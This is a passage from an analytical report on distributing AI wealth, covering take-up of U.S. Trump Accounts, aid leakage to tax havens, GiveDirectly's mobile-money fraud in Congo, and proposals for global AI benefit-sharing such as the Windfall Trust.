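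Accepting gifts of stock may open the program to capture. In May, Gerstner called a report that officials were discussing such gifts "misleading" and said that all the money would stay in index funds. Semafor then reported that Musk was in talks to donate shares, and the Treasury announced before the July launch that it would accept stock. This sequence doesn't prove that Musk shaped the rules. The Treasury published them, lets other donors use them, and may revise them after public comment. A court could also reject them, because the law otherwise limits the accounts to index funds. The Treasury responds that nobody uses money from the account to buy donated shares.

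### What Maine and Oklahoma found

Earlier children's savings programs had already shown that participation depends heavily on whether parents have to sign up. In 2008 Maine began a program that required parents to opt in. Only about 40 percent did, despite a recruitment campaign costing millions of dollars, and children from low-income families were disproportionately left out. In 2014 the state began enrolling children automatically unless their parents opted out, and participation rose to 100 percent. This was a before-and-after comparison in one state, but such a large rise immediately after the sign-up requirement ended is hard to attribute to anything else.

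In a randomized trial called SEED for Oklahoma Kids, the state automatically opened accounts in its college savings plan, each with $1,000, for newborns whom researchers had chosen at random. Only one of more than 1,300 families opted out, for religious reasons, so participation was 99.9 percent. Huang and Roll, who report these results, were arguing for automatic enrolment and work at the university centre that has studied the trial for 18 years. Their institutional interest matters little for this figure, because families counted as participants without having to do anything.

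The Treasury has since done much of what they recommended, but it made only the account automatic, while Oklahoma also made the deposit automatic. Maine's opt-in period is therefore the closer comparison for the $1,000 deposit. The federal program's rate after five months is 25 percent, still well below Maine's 40 percent.

Oklahoma's results also help estimate what the deposit might be worth. The original $1,000 had grown to about $2,600 after 17 years, or roughly 5.8 percent a year. At that rate, it would become about $22,000 after 55 years. The federal website projects that $1,000 in a Trump Account could become $243,000 by age 55, which requires more than 10 percent a year. Trump Accounts hold only stocks, so they may well grow faster than Oklahoma's plan did, but they probably won't sustain the return needed to reach the website's figure.

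### Where the $1,000 gets lost

Almost all children eligible for the federal deposit have an account, but only about 25 percent have the money. A September survey by the nonprofit Commonwealth, reported by EconoTimes, found that 65 percent of parents whose children qualified knew about the accounts. If no other parents claimed the money, about 38 percent of those who knew finished the process, since 0.65 × 0.38 is about 0.25.

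If the other parents were informed and completed the process at the same rate, delivery would rise from 25 percent to 38 percent, close to what Maine achieved with its recruitment campaign. Paying the deposit automatically could bring delivery close to 100 percent. These estimates are rough because the survey is older than the payment count, but advertising alone would probably leave most eligible children without the money.

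The available figures do not show how many parents failed to claim the account and how many claimed it but missed the election. If both steps had the same completion rate, it would be 50 percent, because half of a half is a quarter. Automatic creation removed an earlier step but apparently had little effect on deposits because the families stopped by that step did not complete the later ones.

Primack gives three main reasons why parents haven't claimed accounts. Many do not know about them, and the Treasury appears to have bought no advertising, though the government has begun sending letters and emails. Claiming an account takes many clicks and requires photographs and sensitive information. And some parents dislike the president whose name is on the accounts. One father told Fortune that he would rather put $1,000 of his own money into a different account for his daughter. That is a choice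 rather than an administrative failure, but a child whose parents refused and could not afford to do the same would have less.

### Are poorer families missing out?

The government has published very little on take-up by income. In July the White House reported in *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony* (2026) that over 86 percent of requests for accounts had come from families earning less than $200,000 a year. Roughly the same share of all American households earns less than that, so the figure is about what one would expect if income made no difference to who requests an account. It also groups families earning $20,000 with families earning $190,000, so it cannot show whether the poorest families are signing up.

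Dell's figure isn't strong evidence of low take-up in poorer areas. By July, parents nationwide had activated accounts for about 5 million children too old for the $1,000, roughly 7 percent of that group, so a claim rate below 10 percent among the Dells' recipients is not unusual for their age. To measure any income gap, the Treasury would have to publish claims by ZIP code and age, or match them to parents' tax returns.

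Maine's experience is the best reason to expect a gap. The federal process also requires a smartphone or internet access, proof of identity and some confidence with official forms, all of which poorer parents are more likely to lack.

### Is it too early to judge?

In the program's defense, it was only five months old in early December, and most of the accounts had existed for about two months. Creating 60 million of them at once was a considerable achievement. Dell calculated that at the November pace of 10,000 claims a day, parents would need nearly seven years to claim the accounts he had funded. At 3 million a week, they could claim all 60 million automatic accounts in 20 weeks. The surge in claims followed the promise of free SpaceX shares, however, and may fade once the company has handed them out.

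Tax season should help more children get enrolled. The IRS had earlier counted more than 4 million children whose parents signed them up on forms attached to tax returns, so this was already the main route into the program. Primack expects most major tax-filing services to include the option in early 2027, when many parents will be entering their children's details anyway. But families who earn too little to have to file a return could still miss the option.

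Congress has authorized the $1,000 deposit only for children born by the end of 2028. Before then, it will have to decide whether to extend the deposit to later births, and it could let the Treasury pay it without waiting for a parent to request it.

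## Who would pay people in other countries?

National governments, aid agencies or a new global body could make the payments, but none of the main proposals settles which. Whoever draws up the list of recipients can leave people off it. Some of the aid sent through governments has probably ended up in offshore accounts. Cash sent to people's phones has mostly arrived, though in one Congolese province a charity's staff stole it from about 1,900 families.

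AI companies often make promises to the whole world. OpenAI's mission refers to "all of humanity", and *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's aim to "ensure AI benefits everyone". The proposed funds are narrower. S. 4825, the Sanders bill, refers to payments for "the American people", and OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake. According to Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2021 that large companies put shares into a public fund that would have paid only U.S. citizens.

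The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. One of their five arguments rests on human rights, such as the right in the Universal Declaration to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". They concede that this argument loses force once people's basic needs are met, so it supports paying the poorest first more than paying everyone equally. They leave open how to deliver the benefit.

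Anyone paying people worldwide has to know that each person exists, has not already collected the money and has some way to receive it. National governments already keep registers and pay pensions, so they could probably do this most cheaply. But a government could leave out an ethnic minority or a district that votes for the opposition. An aid agency would choose which countries and villages to serve, and could leave when its donors lost interest. A new global body could apply one rule everywhere, but it would have to get identity records from governments or collect its own, and voters could not remove its managers.

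### Money that passes through governments

Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, looked for signs that powerful people were diverting aid. They studied 22 countries where World Bank aid averaged at least 2 percent of national income between 1990 and 2010. For each quarter, they compared the aid a country received with changes in its residents' foreign bank deposits. They separated deposits in 17 havens known for secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, from those in other financial centres, such as Germany and France.

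When a country received aid worth 1 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP), its residents' deposits in havens grew by about 3.4 percent more than expected in the same quarter. Deposits in the other centres did not rise. Haven deposits averaged about 2.2 percent of GDP, so the leakage rate was:

Leakage = (3.4% × 2.2% of GDP) ÷ (1% of GDP) ≈ 7.5%

About $7.50 went to havens for every $100 of aid. Haven deposits did not grow unusually fast in the year before or after a payment. The result held when Andersen and colleagues left out quarters with wars, coups, natural disasters or financial crises.

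The main weakness is that the data do not show who owned the deposits. Local contractors might have earned the money honestly and moved it abroad. Andersen and colleagues reply that deposits rose more when foreign firms won a larger share of the contracts and when the World Bank later judged the projects unsatisfactory. Both patterns fit theft better than honest business, but most of these differences were too small to rule out chance. A more direct calculation put leakage at about 9 percent, but the margin of error included zero.

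The study caused a dispute before it came out. ProMarket's *The World Bank's Papergate* covered allegations that the World Bank had tried to suppress it. The Bank said its reviews had improved the draft. Rappler reported that an earlier version said aid payments "cause" increases in offshore deposits, while a later one said they "coincide with" them. The weaker wording is fairer because nobody can see who owns the accounts. In *Aid diversion, accountability and questions unanswered*, Damianos (2020) discussed how elites get hold of aid and how others could hold them accountable.

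The leakage rate for an AI dividend is hard to predict. The estimate fell to about 4 percent, and could have been zero, in a wider group of 46 countries, but it was about 15 percent in the seven most dependent on aid. A large dividend would make poor countries more dependent on outside money, which suggests a rate toward the upper end. But Andersen and colleagues found no effect for aid to "human development", the category that includes social protection and is closest to a cash payment.

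Their estimate also leaves out money that people spent on property at home or hid through shell companies. It omits petty theft that didn't require a foreign bank account, such as when officials in Andhra Pradesh padded village work records.

### Money sent to people's phones

GiveDirectly, an American charity, sends cash to poor households through mobile money, which lets people receive and spend money using a phone's SIM card. GiveDirectly's *2025 Risk & Ethics Report* (2026) states that the charity delivered $146 million to 439,000 people in ten countries in 2025, and that its known losses to fraud were 0.27 percent. Unlike many organizations, GiveDirectly counts bribes and thefts that happen after the money arrives.

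The 0.27 percent covers only fraud that GiveDirectly found, while Andersen and colleagues estimated the total flow to havens, including money that no auditor had noticed. The two figures therefore don't show that direct payment is almost 30 times safer than payment through governments.

The charity's worst known case shows how a small average can hide a large local loss. Recipients normally register their SIM cards with independent agents. In South Kivu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, the nearest agent was often a long and dangerous journey away, so GiveDirectly let its own staff register the cards. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) explains what some of them did:

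1. They registered a SIM card in a recipient's name and kept it.
2. They put a different card in the recipient's phone.
3. When payments began in August 2022, they collected the money with help from former staff and mobile money agents.
4. Colleagues in the audit team and call centre suppressed complaints from families who had received nothing.

In January 2023, newly hired auditors noticed signs of a similar scheme in Ituri, another province in eastern Congo. GiveDirectly eventually put the loss at just under $1.2 million, or 0.8 percent of what it delivered worldwide in 2022. But about 1,900 of the 5,191 families in the South Kivu program had lost their first five months of payments. Devex's *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme* reported that an early estimate of the loss, $900,000, was about 13 percent of the program's two-year budget of $7 million.

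GiveDirectly recovered only $11,500. It promised to replace the stolen payments and began restarting the program in February 2024. According to The African Mirror's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*, some families had run up debts while they waited, and the charity said it could not compensate them for those debts.

The payments always depended partly on the Congolese state. A SIM card has to be registered to a government identity document, and GiveDirectly needed the local prosecutor's help to get the phone company's payment records.

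Preventing fraud takes many people, which makes it harder to expand the model to whole countries. In 2021, about 80 of GiveDirectly's 750 staff worked only on risk, safeguarding and audits, according to GiveDirectly (2021). When the charity reduced face-to-face contact in Malawi in 2025, the share of enrolled people who were ineligible reached 9.8 percent. Extra checks brought it down to 0.8 percent. A remote-payment project for displaced people in Congo lost 2.98 percent to fraud, about 11 times the charity's average.

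GiveDirectly had 1,158 staff in 2025, or one for every 380 recipients. At that ratio, paying the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty would take about 1.8 million staff. A larger payer could probably manage with fewer, but the results in Malawi and Congo suggest that it would lose more money if it reduced contact with recipients too much.

### Sharing money, computing power or models

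Dennis and colleagues divide international benefit-sharing into three kinds: sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished models, and the money AI earns. Most proposals give little detail about who would choose the recipients, so some answers below are inferences from how each plan would work.

| Route | Who would choose recipients | Who could cut them off |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid paid for by AI taxes | The donor government, often with the recipient's government | The donor's legislature |
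| A fund run by many countries | The fund's board | The board, or contributors who stop paying |
| A company's gift through a charity | The company picks the charity, which picks the households | Either of them |
| Subsidized computing power | Whoever applies the eligibility rules | The donors or the owner of the computers |
| Online access to a model | The developer, within its government's export rules | The developer or its government, at once |
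| A copy of the model kept in the recipient country | A licensed local organization | That organization or its government |

Money is the most flexible of the three, since people can spend it on AI or on anything else. The simplest way to share it would be for governments to tax AI profits and increase their aid budgets. But in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries gave more than the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income, so Dennis and colleagues expect voters to be hard to persuade. A fund with many contributors could make grants, or it could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. Any of that money sent through national governments could leak the way the World Bank's existing aid does.

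*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that donors and development banks help pay for institutions in poorer countries to get access to computing power. It calls for published eligibility criteria and independent review, which would give a rejected university more protection than most of these plans offer. Households would benefit only indirectly, from what the institutions built.

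Access to AI models could reach individuals, but many could not afford it or get online. In January 2025, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access. Subsidies or lower local prices would make subscriptions more affordable, but people would still need a reliable connection to use them.

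How a country gets access to AI also determines how easily it can lose that access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two options for a model that several countries develop together. Users could connect to it directly, or a licensed organization in each participating state could receive a copy and serve local users. A foreign government could cut off direct connections overnight. Taking back a copy would be much harder, though the government could withhold later versions.

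### Would states share only to win agreements?

Countries that lead in AI have reasons not to share it, as Sam Manning, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the podcast *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024). These countries want to keep their advantage over rivals, and the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips.

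*Sharing the AI Windfall* treats sharing as a trade. For example, the United States could offer allies monitored access to its best models in return for action to stop the spread of AI weapons. The essay compares this to the Marshall Plan, which helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War and strengthened American alliances and markets. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise suggests that sharing could persuade countries that are behind in AI to join a treaty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international body that could offer its members safe AI systems if they accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

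This plausibly explains why a powerful country would pay, but countries would receive benefits according to their bargaining power instead of their need. Taiwan makes chips that the United States wants, so it could ask for a good deal. A poor country with no chip factories and no AI industry would have much less to offer. The payments might also go to governments, since governments sign treaties. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions paying citizens of other countries directly as an alternative, but does not explain who would select them.

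The giver must also be able to withdraw a benefit offered in trade, or the recipient could take it and ignore the agreement. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country might come to rely on foreign AI for its public services and then face threats to cut off access. The country could end up worse off than if it had never received the help.

The recipient, in contrast, worries that the giver will break its promise. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests treaties, outside inspectors and valuable assets held in escrow, which a country would lose if it broke the deal. But it concedes that these may fail if one country becomes so powerful through AI that it no longer fears the penalties.

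### The Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust has the most universal plan. It is an existing nonprofit, unlike the distributor of the same name sketched in the 2020 windfall clause report, and it grew out of research at the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on risks from powerful technology. Yelizarova, a founding researcher, proposes a "global dividend" that would pay individuals regularly, starting in the poorest communities and expanding as more money comes in. The money could come from shares in AI companies, taxes, or fees on firms that replace large parts of their workforce with AI.

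Yelizarova wants each person to have a legal claim to the dividend. She contrasts Alaska, where legislators can cut the payment, with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members share casino profits. Tribal law protects those payments of $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year. But the tribe has its own government and laws, while a global trust would need some country's courts to enforce a claim from a farmer in Malawi.

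The plan does not settle who would choose recipients or who could cut them off. To pay the poorest first, someone has to decide who they are, and in the Indonesian village trials even the more accurate method misclassified about 30 percent of households. The trust's planners have considered several legal forms, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a *waqf* (a permanent endowment under Islamic law), according to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*. The choice matters because members of an association can usually vote to change its rules, while trustees owe legal duties to the beneficiaries.

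For now, the organization mainly does research and writing. Cheng describes it as a nonprofit that guides society through the economic transition to AI and publishes articles and a newsletter.

### Should a global payer bypass governments?

Dennis and colleagues note that people may reasonably object to outsiders deciding how to distribute money within a country, especially a large amount. In a country of 100 million people with an average income of $700 a year, paying everyone a dollar a day would cost $36.5 billion a year, more than half the size of the economy. An outside body that could stop those payments might have more power over the country than its finance minister, and voters could not remove it. In South Kivu, GiveDirectly's staff stole money from families, who then depended on the same charity to investigate the theft and decide what they were owed.

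Governments could also refuse to cooperate. They could deny the payer permission to operate, withhold identity records or order phone companies to block the transfers. Yelizarova expects resistance from those who do not want to give up sovereignty. Refusing would be politically risky for an elected government, though less so for a dictator, if citizens knew how much they were losing, just as Alaskans knew what a cut to their dividend would cost them.

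The main reply is that sending money through a government does not make anyone accountable to the people meant to receive it. Andersen and colleagues found larger flows to havens from more autocratic countries, although the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. GiveDirectly handled the South Kivu fraud badly at first, but it published the loss, brought in outside reviewers and promised to replace the stolen payments. By contrast, nobody has established who received the money in the havens.

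The objection is therefore strongest where a government answers to its voters and the payments would be large and permanent. It is much weaker where officials steal aid or exclude people who need it, but those officials are the most likely to refuse payments they cannot control.

As a compromise, the government could supply the identity register, an outside payer could send the money, and an independent body could publish the amounts and hear appeals. This would make it harder for officials to take the money, but they could still keep people off the register. The independent body would need the power to add missing names, and a government that had left people out on purpose would probably refuse to grant it.
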